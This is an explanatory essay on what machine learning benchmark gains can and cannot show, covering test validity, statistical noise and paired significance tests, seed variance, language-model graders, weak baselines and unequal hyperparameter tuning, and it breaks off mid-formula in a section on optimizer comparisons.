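# Benchmark Gains as Evidence of Progress in Machine Learning Research

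## What a benchmark gain is and what people infer from it

To argue that a new method is better, machine learning researchers mostly run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark gain is the difference between a new system's score and an earlier system's score on the same benchmark. People who cite a gain tend to infer something larger from it, for instance that the new system reasons better or that the field is moving fast. Whether the gain supports the larger claim depends on the benchmark's design, how the researchers ran the comparison, and the claim itself.

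### The parts of a benchmark

Developers divide their data into three sets. The system learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose among candidate systems. For example, a developer who has trained twenty versions with different settings keeps the one that scores best on it. The test set is for the final score only, though in practice researchers often reuse it. Developers need a separate test set because scores on the other two can be misleading. A system can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them may reflect memory, and the version that scores best on the validation set is probably a good one that also had some luck on those particular items.

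A metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. The most common is accuracy, the share of items that the system gets right, but what counts as right is itself a choice. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the best-known benchmark in computer vision, used a "top-5" metric, which counts an answer as correct if the proper label is among the system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the example of a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. A system that guesses the correct breed along with tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two closely related breeds, a terrier and some objects from the street around the dog gets none.

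A score means little alone, so researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, an earlier or simpler method. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, and people call the top entry the state of the art.

### How shared tests came to organise the field

Bill Highleyman set out many of these principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. As Freiesleben and Zezulka tell it, early artificial intelligence researchers promised a great deal (one 1966 project had students building a significant part of a visual system in a single summer), and DARPA, the US military research agency that funded much of the work, could not easily tell whether it was making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA therefore made the practice an institution by adopting what people now call the Common Task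 Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public training data and is scored on data they have not seen. In DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI systems could not beat plain statistical approaches, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Universities adopted the same practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, made several datasets available through the UCI repository, and how a standard split into training and test data let researchers rank their algorithms.

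The great success of the practice was the ImageNet competition, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet's presentation that December as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The reported error rate on the competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

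### An example

Most gains are a good deal smaller than AlexNet's. Take an invented benchmark of 500 items. An old method solves 350 of them (70%) and a new method solves 365 (73%). The gain is 15 items, or 3 percentage points. Item by item, the results look like this:

| | New method solves | New method misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method solves | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Old method misses | 45 | 105 | 150 |
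| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

The two methods have the same result on 425 items, so the whole gain comes from the other 75, of which the new method solved 45 and the old method solved 30. A leaderboard shows only 70% and 73%. It would show the same figures if the new method had solved 15 extra items and failed none that the old method solved, which would be rather different evidence.

### Six claims that people rest on a gain

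The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, with the evidence that each one adds.

| Claim | What it means in the example | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score on these items | The new method solved 365 of these 500 items and the old one 350 | Records of both runs, with one scoring rule for both |
| A higher score on new items of the same kind | The new method would also solve more of the next 5,000 items from the same procedure | Enough items, a fair sample of them, and no influence of the test items on the system |
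| More of the named ability | The new method is better at, say, reasoning | Gains on other tests of the ability, and an argument that the items and the metric capture it |
| A better outcome in use | People who switch to the new method get better results | Outcomes from actual use, or proof that the score predicts them |
| A new idea as the cause | The idea raised the score, and extra tuning or computing power did not | A comparison in which the old method gets the same tuning and computing power |
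| Progress of the field | Researchers are getting better at this kind of problem | The same trend across many methods, research groups and tests |

The step from these items to new items is the one with a worked-out theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it in terms of error. For a system $f$ and $n$ test items, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

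where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. In the example it is 0.30 for the old method and 0.27 for the new. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over all the items that the same source could produce. The empirical error is a good estimate of it if the test data are independent of the system, if the items are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions can do, usually at the price of a wider margin of error.

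Statistics alone cannot support inferences beyond that point. Psychologists call the ability that a test is supposed to measure a construct, and Freiesleben and Zezulka use psychologists' theory of test validity to divide the inference from a gain to the construct into two parts. The first part is empirical and concerns whether the gain reappears on other benchmarks for the same ability. The second is largely a matter of argument about whether the items, the classes and the metric describe the ability at all. A claim about use needs further support, since a system can have an ability and still be unhelpful where people deploy it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, whereas a real workplace task often depends on other tasks and other people, and its goal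 may change along the way.

The claim about the cause does not quite fit this order, because it can be true of a gain that does not extend beyond the 500 items. Knowing the cause is essential for a researcher deciding which idea to build on, but a hospital buying software does not need to know it, since the software works better even if the only reason is more computing power. The order therefore roughly reflects how much evidence each claim requires, and a claim further down does not always imply the ones above it.

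### Fixing the claim before judging the evidence

Researchers can easily collect evidence for one of the six claims and announce another. Medical statisticians had a similar problem and addressed it by specifying first what they wanted to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), from the international body that harmonises rules for testing medicines, calls this target the estimand, "a precise description of the treatment effect reflecting the clinical question". Researchers should define the estimand before the trial, and only then choose an estimator, the method for calculating the number called the estimate.

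In *The estimands framework*, Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) use a trial of two ways of managing fluids during emergency bowel surgery to show why the order matters. Some patients enter the trial and then have their operation cancelled. An analysis of everyone correctly estimates how the two methods differ whether or not surgery takes place. But the fluids cannot affect a patient who never has the operation, so including such patients pulls the measured effect towards zero. Doctors would usually want the effect in patients who do undergo surgery, which requires a different analysis.

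Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, apply the framework to machine learning. Their estimand has four components: the population of cases that the claim covers, how the evaluators obtain and handle data, the metric, and how they combine individual results into one figure. Each can change the conclusion. On a benchmark that tests whether language models follow formatting instructions, they found that Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, against 80% and 45% for Mistral 7b. Llama scores higher overall only when easy questions make up more than about 53% of the total, so neither model can be called better without specifying the population.

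In another case, they compared a linear model of California house prices with a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no splits. The linear model's typical error was around $200,000 and the tree's was $74,000. Yet leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard way of estimating error from the training data, picked the worse model in 75.3% of 50,000 simulated runs. The cause was a few districts with extreme values. A sample of 2,000 can easily miss these districts, and the linear model sometimes predicted prices in the negative millions for them. Whether they belong in the target population depends on what the claim is meant to cover, which a more careful calculation cannot settle.

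In the invented example, one estimand would be the difference between the two methods in expected accuracy on new items from the same procedure, with one attempt per item and a fixed time limit. The time limit can affect the measured gain. Suppose the new method ran out of time on 10 of the 135 items it missed, while the old method always finished. If the researchers count those 10 as failures, the new method scores 73%. If they drop them, it scores 365 out of 490, or 74.5%, and the gain grows by half. Either rule may suit some purpose. But a researcher who chooses the rule after seeing both scores can choose the one that gives the higher score, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell.

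Researchers can still revise the inference they intend to draw. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend defining it first and constraining it at the end in light of the evidence, and they expect this process to take several rounds. Narrowing a claim because the evidence is limited seems harmless, but researchers should avoid switching to a different claim because the data happen to favour it.

Even in medicine, the use of estimands is not fully settled. Kahan and colleagues report that regulators in Europe and the United States now require them in applications. But the experts behind the main reporting guideline for randomised trials could not agree to include them, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.

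### Internal and external validity

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from subfields as different as recommender systems and computer vision, and sorted the evaluation failures they found. Their classification depends on distinguishing a learning problem, which is a particular dataset plus a metric, from a task, which is an abstract statement such as "classify images". They define a benchmark as a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task.

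Internal validity concerns problems within a single learning problem. These include differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overfitting through reuse of the test set, and weak baselines. For example, settings that papers often leave unreported can change BLEU, an automatic score for translations, by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, the top two systems were 0.14 points apart.

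External validity concerns the link between the learning problem and the task. A score may be sound for the learning problem and still mislead people about the task. Classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays did well on their benchmark partly by detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant subsets.

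Liao and colleagues also separate two meanings of "it generalises". Algorithm transfer means that one method's advantage over its baseline on one problem reappears on another. Learning problem transfer means that the trend over all methods on one problem matches the trend on another. The inventor of the 73% method needs to show algorithm transfer, while anyone who claims that the field has progressed needs to show learning problem transfer. Papers often give little evidence of either. In a random sample of 103 benchmarking papers from 2016 to 2021, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

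The review draws on papers that set out to examine evaluations critically, so it is good evidence of which failures recur across subfields but poor evidence of how often published gains don't reflect real progress.

### Do benchmarks mislead, or did they drive progress?

Some critics think the problem goes deeper than careless practice. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite dataset can represent something as open-ended as "visual understanding", and compare the attempt to a storybook museum that claims to hold everything in the world. They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to treating them as measures of general ability. Others worry about how benchmark competition affects research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow benchmarks for how quickly other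 approaches faded after deep learning took off around 2014, because accuracy contests favour methods that reliably improve with scale. *Position* (2026) proposes treating the idea, rather than the marginal leaderboard gain, as the unit of scientific value.

Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of this. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, he lists the charges of narrow goals, gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and writes that "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. He argues that this happened because a benchmark's ranking of systems often stays the same on other datasets, even though the scores do not.

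Benchmark gains can also persuade skeptics to take a method seriously. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet.

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are addressing different claims. Raji and colleagues object to inferring a named ability from a score. Hardt defends rankings and the field's progress over a decade, and one can hold both positions. They leave open whether machine learning would have done as well, or better, with less competition over scores. Nobody can rerun the 2010s to find out, and in his essay Hardt calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". AlexNet's 11-point lead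 on a familiar test is also weak support for trusting a 3-point gain on an arbitrary one.

Hardt does not expect benchmark rankings to stay as reliable as they have been on their own. Developers train language models on huge crawls of the web, so a worse model may outrank a better one because its training data included more material resembling the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

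## Checking that the gain is larger than chance

In the invented example, the two methods differ on 75 items: the new method solved 45 and the old method solved the other 30. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to solve any one of these items, and a split of 45 to 30 would still sometimes occur. Anyone judging the gain therefore needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

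### Where the noise comes from

Chance enters a score at several points, and no single kind of repetition covers them all.

| Source of noise | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The items that happened to end up in the benchmark | Calculate it from the spread of results across items (reruns on the same items cannot reveal it) | More items |
| Random choices when the model answers | Run the same trained model again on the same items | Several answers per item, averaged |
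| Random choices in training | Train the system again from the start | Several training runs, averaged |
| The grader | Grade the same answers again, with the same grader and with others | More graders, or a better grading procedure |

Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of one unchanged model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The evaluations differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. The scores were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%, although each was already an average over eight attempts per problem. The averages across four such contests were much closer, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%, and the seed with the lowest score on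 AIME 2024 had the highest average.

Luck in the choice of questions is harder to see. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, reruns would reproduce the 2-point gap, but with a new set of 100 questions each score would typically change by about 5 points.

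The claim determines which sources of randomness matter. The randomness of training matters when the claim is that a method is better, because a second run of the same method would have produced a somewhat different model. It can be ignored when the claim is only that one particular trained model is better.

### The margin of error in the example

The simplest calculation treats the two scores as independent. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one, is then

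$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{500}} \approx 0.0285.$$

A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, so the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere from −2.6 to 8.6 points.

But both methods took the same test. An easy draw of items lifts both scores, and subtracting the results item by item removes most of that shared luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends it wherever two models answer the same questions. If the new method alone solves $b$ items and the old method alone solves $c$, the paired standard error is

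$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{75 - \frac{15^2}{500}} \approx 0.0173.$$

The margin shrinks to 3.4 points, and the plausible range is now −0.4 to 6.4. The sign test is another way to use the pairs. It sets aside the 425 items on which the methods agree and gives the probability that at least 45 of the other 75 would favour the new method if each were a fair coin toss:

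$$p = \sum_{k=45}^{75} \binom{75}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{75} \approx 0.05.$$

This figure is one-sided, so researchers who would have reported a difference in either direction should double it, to about 0.11. The evidence for the new method is therefore only suggestive.

Readers often have only the leaderboard scores. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the example, this gives a margin of 4.0 points, slightly wider than the true margin of 3.4.

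All these formulas assume the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well miss several of the questions about it. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

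Many papers do not check whether a gain is larger than chance. Suitable tests for translation research have been available since at least 2004. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the share testing for statistical significance peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply from 2016. Authors mostly relied on the size of the difference instead. To show how this can mislead, Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with the same token (a word or piece of a word) repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, which would count as an enormous gap in most translation papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Practice has not improved much with language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers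 that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How many items a 3-point gain needs

A gain can be real even when a test fails to rule out chance. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the new method really is 3 points better, a comparison on 500 items would reach the usual two-sided 5% threshold only about 41% of the time.

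Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true gain of $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. Within the brackets, $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the true difference between the methods, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from random answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per item. With one answer each, the bracket is simply the variance of the item-by-item differences, which is 0.149 in the example. That gives

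$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.149}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}300.$$

Treating the scores as independent would raise this to about 3,550.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose one new idea in ten adds 3 points and the rest add nothing. If 100 ideas were each tested on 500 items, about five of the ten good ones would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and so would four or five of the 90 useless ones. Nearly half of the "significant" gains would therefore be false.

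Writing another 800 items is expensive, but with language models it is often cheaper to average several answers to each item. If two-thirds of the 0.149 came from randomness in the answers, averaging ten answers per item would cut the required number of items from 1,300 to about 520. Wang's measurements suggest that this split is realistic, since noise from answers usually exceeded noise from items once he paired the models. In a real case he reports, which starts almost exactly where the invented one does, two versions of a model differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 coding tasks. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive training checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. With enough repetitions, a small gain can therefore be shown convincingly on an ordinary benchmark.

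Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would remove into differences between items that averaging would not remove.

### Reruns over seeds

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, show how much rerunning experiments can change the results reported in a literature. They ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. They then re-evaluated published methods for improving mathematical reasoning under one standard set-up, with ten seeds on the smallest tests. Several of these methods apply reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the same starting model. The figures below are average scores, with the standard deviation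 between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15%, which disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues also count STILL-3 as a failure, but its case is less clear. The figures after the ± sign describe single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to randomness in the models' answers. On AIME 2025, its lead was only 1.7 points. Running ten seeds on the same 30 problems doesn't show how much a lead depends on which problems were chosen. DeepScaleR's lead was about 8 points in both years.

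Some gains remained in the reruns. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains on certain less heavily trained models, and the gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models held up well. OpenThinker, which was fine-tuned this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on 30 questions may give different results. Both methods should also run on the same hardware, since moving one model between computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

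None of this measures the randomness of training, which takes far more compute to repeat. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs for reasoning in Greek that differed only in the seed. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. Much of the low score may have come from formatting, since in 41% of cases the model from that run never produced the answer line that the scorer required.

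Researchers in reinforcement learning had run into this problem some years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most papers had used three or five runs. They found that one algorithm that looked worse than another in published results may have been better. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20% in their median score across games. Since few laboratories could do that many runs, they recommended reporting a range instead of a single number, and averaging the middle half of the scores, which varies less than the median.

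In the invented example, suppose that each method's true accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The margin on the gain then grows from 3.4 to 4.4 points. Even unlimited test items would reduce it only to 2.8 points, and reducing it further would require more training runs.

### The no-change control

Researchers can directly measure how large a "gain" noise can produce by running the same system through the whole evaluation twice and treating the second run as if it were a new method.

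In *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own output, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unaltered model the same 200 maths problems twice, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The model appeared to learn 6 problems and lose 9, mainly because the server processed requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic. When the researchers instead compared success rates over 128 attempts per problem, they found one loss and no gains.

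In that test 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. At the same rate, about 38 of the 500 items in the invented example would change between two runs of the old method, and the two scores would usually be within 2.4 points of each other. The 3-point gain is outside that range, but this control does not replace the paired test. A system has no real advantage over itself on any item, so the control leaves out luck in the choice of items.

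The control is itself a noisy measurement. Xu and colleagues also counted problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts and then solved at least once in the next 128. The unaltered model "gained" 7 of 25 such problems. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but the false rate under this stricter rule was still 5.8% over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the unaltered model. Four evaluations of that model were too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the estimate settled only with nine. These extra controls can add little work, because a study that trains several systems from one starting model usually evaluates that model each time.

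The gain from training on solutions from a stronger model held up across three training seeds, with accuracy on 60 AIME problems rising by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points. Training on the model's own majority answers changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, so researchers who ran only the first seed could have reported a gain.

### When a language model does the grading

Many benchmarks for open-ended writing use another language model as the grader, or "judge". Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine graders score dozens of systems from 0 to 5, three times over, and split the variation into its parts. For a system's score relative to the others, the error variance is

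$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{I} + \frac{V_{\text{graders}}}{G} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{I\,G} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{I\,G\,R},$$

with $I$ items, $G$ graders and $R$ repeats, where each $V$ is one part of the variation. The important term is the second. It reflects disagreement between graders about which systems are good, and the number of items does not appear in it. A benchmark with a single grader therefore has an error floor that no number of extra items can lower.

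At the usual item counts, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four sets of items. Anand then collected 60 improvements that published papers had claimed on such scales, and their median was 0.28 points. This comparison is rough because most of the improvements came from benchmarks whose smallest detectable difference he had not measured. The comparison is exact for 17 claims on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions where the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points. All 17 claimed improvements were smaller than that.

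These numbers probably overstate the problem for a careful evaluator today. The nine graders included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and the six current graders alone were considerably more reliable. The floor is also demanding because it tests whether the gain would persist with a different grader. A paper that claims only a higher score from one named grader could support that claim with a smaller gain, though few readers would care about it. The usual procedure also found a false difference between identical systems only 2.5% of the time. The 17 gains may be real, but these measurements are not precise enough to show it.

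Graders did much better when Anand asked them to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a mark. They nearly agreed about the systems, and one grader was enough. But the order of the answers now mattered, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can cancel this effect on average by running both orders, but that does not remove a grader's preference for a particular system's style. Even then, 37 of 53 published gains in win rate were too small to detect with one grader at the usual number of items.

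### Several benchmarks at once

Papers usually report more than one benchmark. If researchers test a method that is no better than the old one on ten independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each benchmark would need a $p$ below 0.005, and the example's 0.05 would clearly fail. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Xu and colleagues used it when testing 60 problems separately, and it produced no false detections in eleven checks on the unaltered model. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now applies these corrections along with paired and clustered tests, so the work involved is no longer a good reason to skip them. The correction should count every test the researchers ran, including those left out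 of the paper and those on variants of the method that they tried and dropped.

### Can gains below the noise add up?

One can reasonably object that these standards would make researchers discard real progress. Ten changes that each add half a point add up to 5 points, but a laboratory that required each one to be statistically significant might adopt none of them. At the example's rate of disagreement between methods, detecting a half-point gain would take about 47,000 items.

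As the objection holds, adopting a change that has no downside is often sensible when the measured gain is positive, even if the evidence is weak. But this does not mean that the published gains can be added together. Ten changes that do nothing could each be tested on a separate draw of 500 items and accepted because the score happened to rise. With the paired standard error of 1.7 points, the accepted changes would appear to add about 1.4 points each on average, and about 14 points together.

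To show that small gains have accumulated, researchers can compare the first version directly with the last, using items that weren't used to decide whether to accept any of the changes. They can also train both versions more than once. This is much easier than testing each step, because detecting a true 5-point difference takes fewer than 500 items at the same rate of disagreement. Even if the total gain is real, the comparison won't show which of the ten changes produced it.

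The re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues contains something close to such a case. s1.1 and Bespoke Stratos, both fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model, scored 19.0% and 20.3% on AIME 2024, a gap well within the noise. But the starting model scored 12.3%, and the best model fine-tuned from it, OpenThinker2, scored 53.0%. On AIME 2025, the starting model scored 7.3% and OpenThinker2 scored 41.0%. The fine-tuned models came from separate projects and were not successive steps. The improvement was also uneven. On MATH500, a broader set of 500 problems, OpenThinker2 scored 81.6%, below the 88.3% of the earlier OpenThinker.

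## Checking baselines, tuning and computing power

Even if further runs show that chance doesn't explain the 3-point gain in the invented example, the gain may not come from the new method's idea. The developers may have copied an outdated score for the old method, tuned their own method for much longer, or given it more computing power. A larger test set doesn't make such a comparison fairer, and only makes the difference more statistically significant.

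A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Find the strongest score that anyone has published for the old method, and try to reproduce it.
2. Tune both methods with the same budget.
3. Give both methods the same computing power and, if they use language models, the same scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and retries).
4. Remove the new method's parts one at a time to see which of them produces the gain.

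### Finding the strongest baseline

Graph learning applies machine learning to networks, such as molecules or papers that cite each other. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers in this field. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly below what another paper had already reported for the same method.

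To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculated how far the better value moves a method towards the best one on the dataset:

$$\frac{|\text{score in the paper} - \text{better published score}|}{|\text{score in the paper} - \text{score of the best method}|}.$$

If someone had already published 72% for the old method in the invented example, the gap between the old and new methods would shrink by two-thirds, from 3 points to 1. In graph learning, the gap shrank by at least half in 38.5% of the cases.

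The 67.1% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because one low entry is enough to count a paper and result tables can be long. Counted by individual result, the share was at most 29.6% on any dataset. The extraction may also have mixed results from different evaluation protocols, and any difference counted as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. Rates were lower for a family of datasets with a maintained leaderboard, so some authors had probably just not found the better value.

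Authors can also leave out a strong baseline. In 57.3% of the papers, every graph method scored lower on the small Cornell dataset than the best known result from a plain neural network that ignores the graph, though some of those papers may have appeared before that result.

Weak baselines are common in other fields too. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them understated how well the numerical methods perform. Stoltz and colleagues also describe an attempt by Chandak and colleagues (2025) to replicate seven papers on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. The claimed improvements did not hold up, because the papers reported much lower scores for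 the models before training than other sources had. The wording of the prompt, a limit on length, or a scorer that fails to recognise correct answers can make such a score too low.

The problem is older than language models. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach could reproduce only 7 of 18 neural recommender systems with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat 6 of those 7. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim also found that papers on systems that learn to judge how alike two images are had claimed large advances for years, when the improvements were marginal at best.

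A reported speed-up can depend mostly on the choice of baseline. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) reports that a kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) tuned by a language model ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version from which the search started. That starting version was therefore already about five times as fast as the first draft before any search. Chen also found that one configuration gave a speed-up of 1.174 on one machine and 1.0049 on another machine of the same model, so researchers who copy a baseline's running time from elsewhere may be measuring differences between machines.

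A published score is only a guide to what the baseline can do. The paper that reported it may have used different data or more lenient scoring, so researchers should run the baseline themselves and explain any shortfall from the published score.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain between equal methods

Developers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Developers tune a method by trying several combinations of hyperparameters on the validation set.

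Now suppose that the old and new methods are equally good. For either one, a combination picked at random gives a true accuracy that averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a normal distribution, and the validation set is large enough to identify the best combination. After $n$ tries, the expected accuracy of the best one is

$$70 + 2\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

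| Tries for the old method | Tries for the new method | Old method | New method | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70.0% | 73.1% | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 50 | 70.0% | 74.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 50 | 73.1% | 74.5% | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 |

In the invented example, trying ten settings for the new method and only one for the old is enough to produce the whole gain. The gain would reappear on new items and in new training runs, because the chosen settings really are better. But it is not evidence for the new idea, since the old method would have improved just as much with ten tries.

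Giving both methods the same tuning budget removes the bias, but luck can still affect the result. With ten tries each, the two methods would end up more than a point apart on average, because one search happens to find better settings. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by repeating the whole search.

An equal tuning budget is also hard to define. Ten tries cover two hyperparameters much better than they cover eight hyperparameters, and the inventors of a method usually know from months of work which values are promising. One partial remedy is to report the best score after one, five, ten and fifty tries, so that readers can compare methods at each of those budgets. Another is to make tuning part of the method. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a track of the AlgoPerf benchmark in which a training algorithm must use one fixed set of hyperparameters on nine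 tasks.

### Tuning and the claims about optimizers

An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training. The standard choice for language models is AdamW, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took the AdamW settings that several of these papers had used as their baseline and changed only the learning rate. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of the claimed improvements.

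They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals in the same way. For each optimizer they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error on held-out text) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. To turn losses into speed-ups, they fitted a curve for AdamW,

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta,$$

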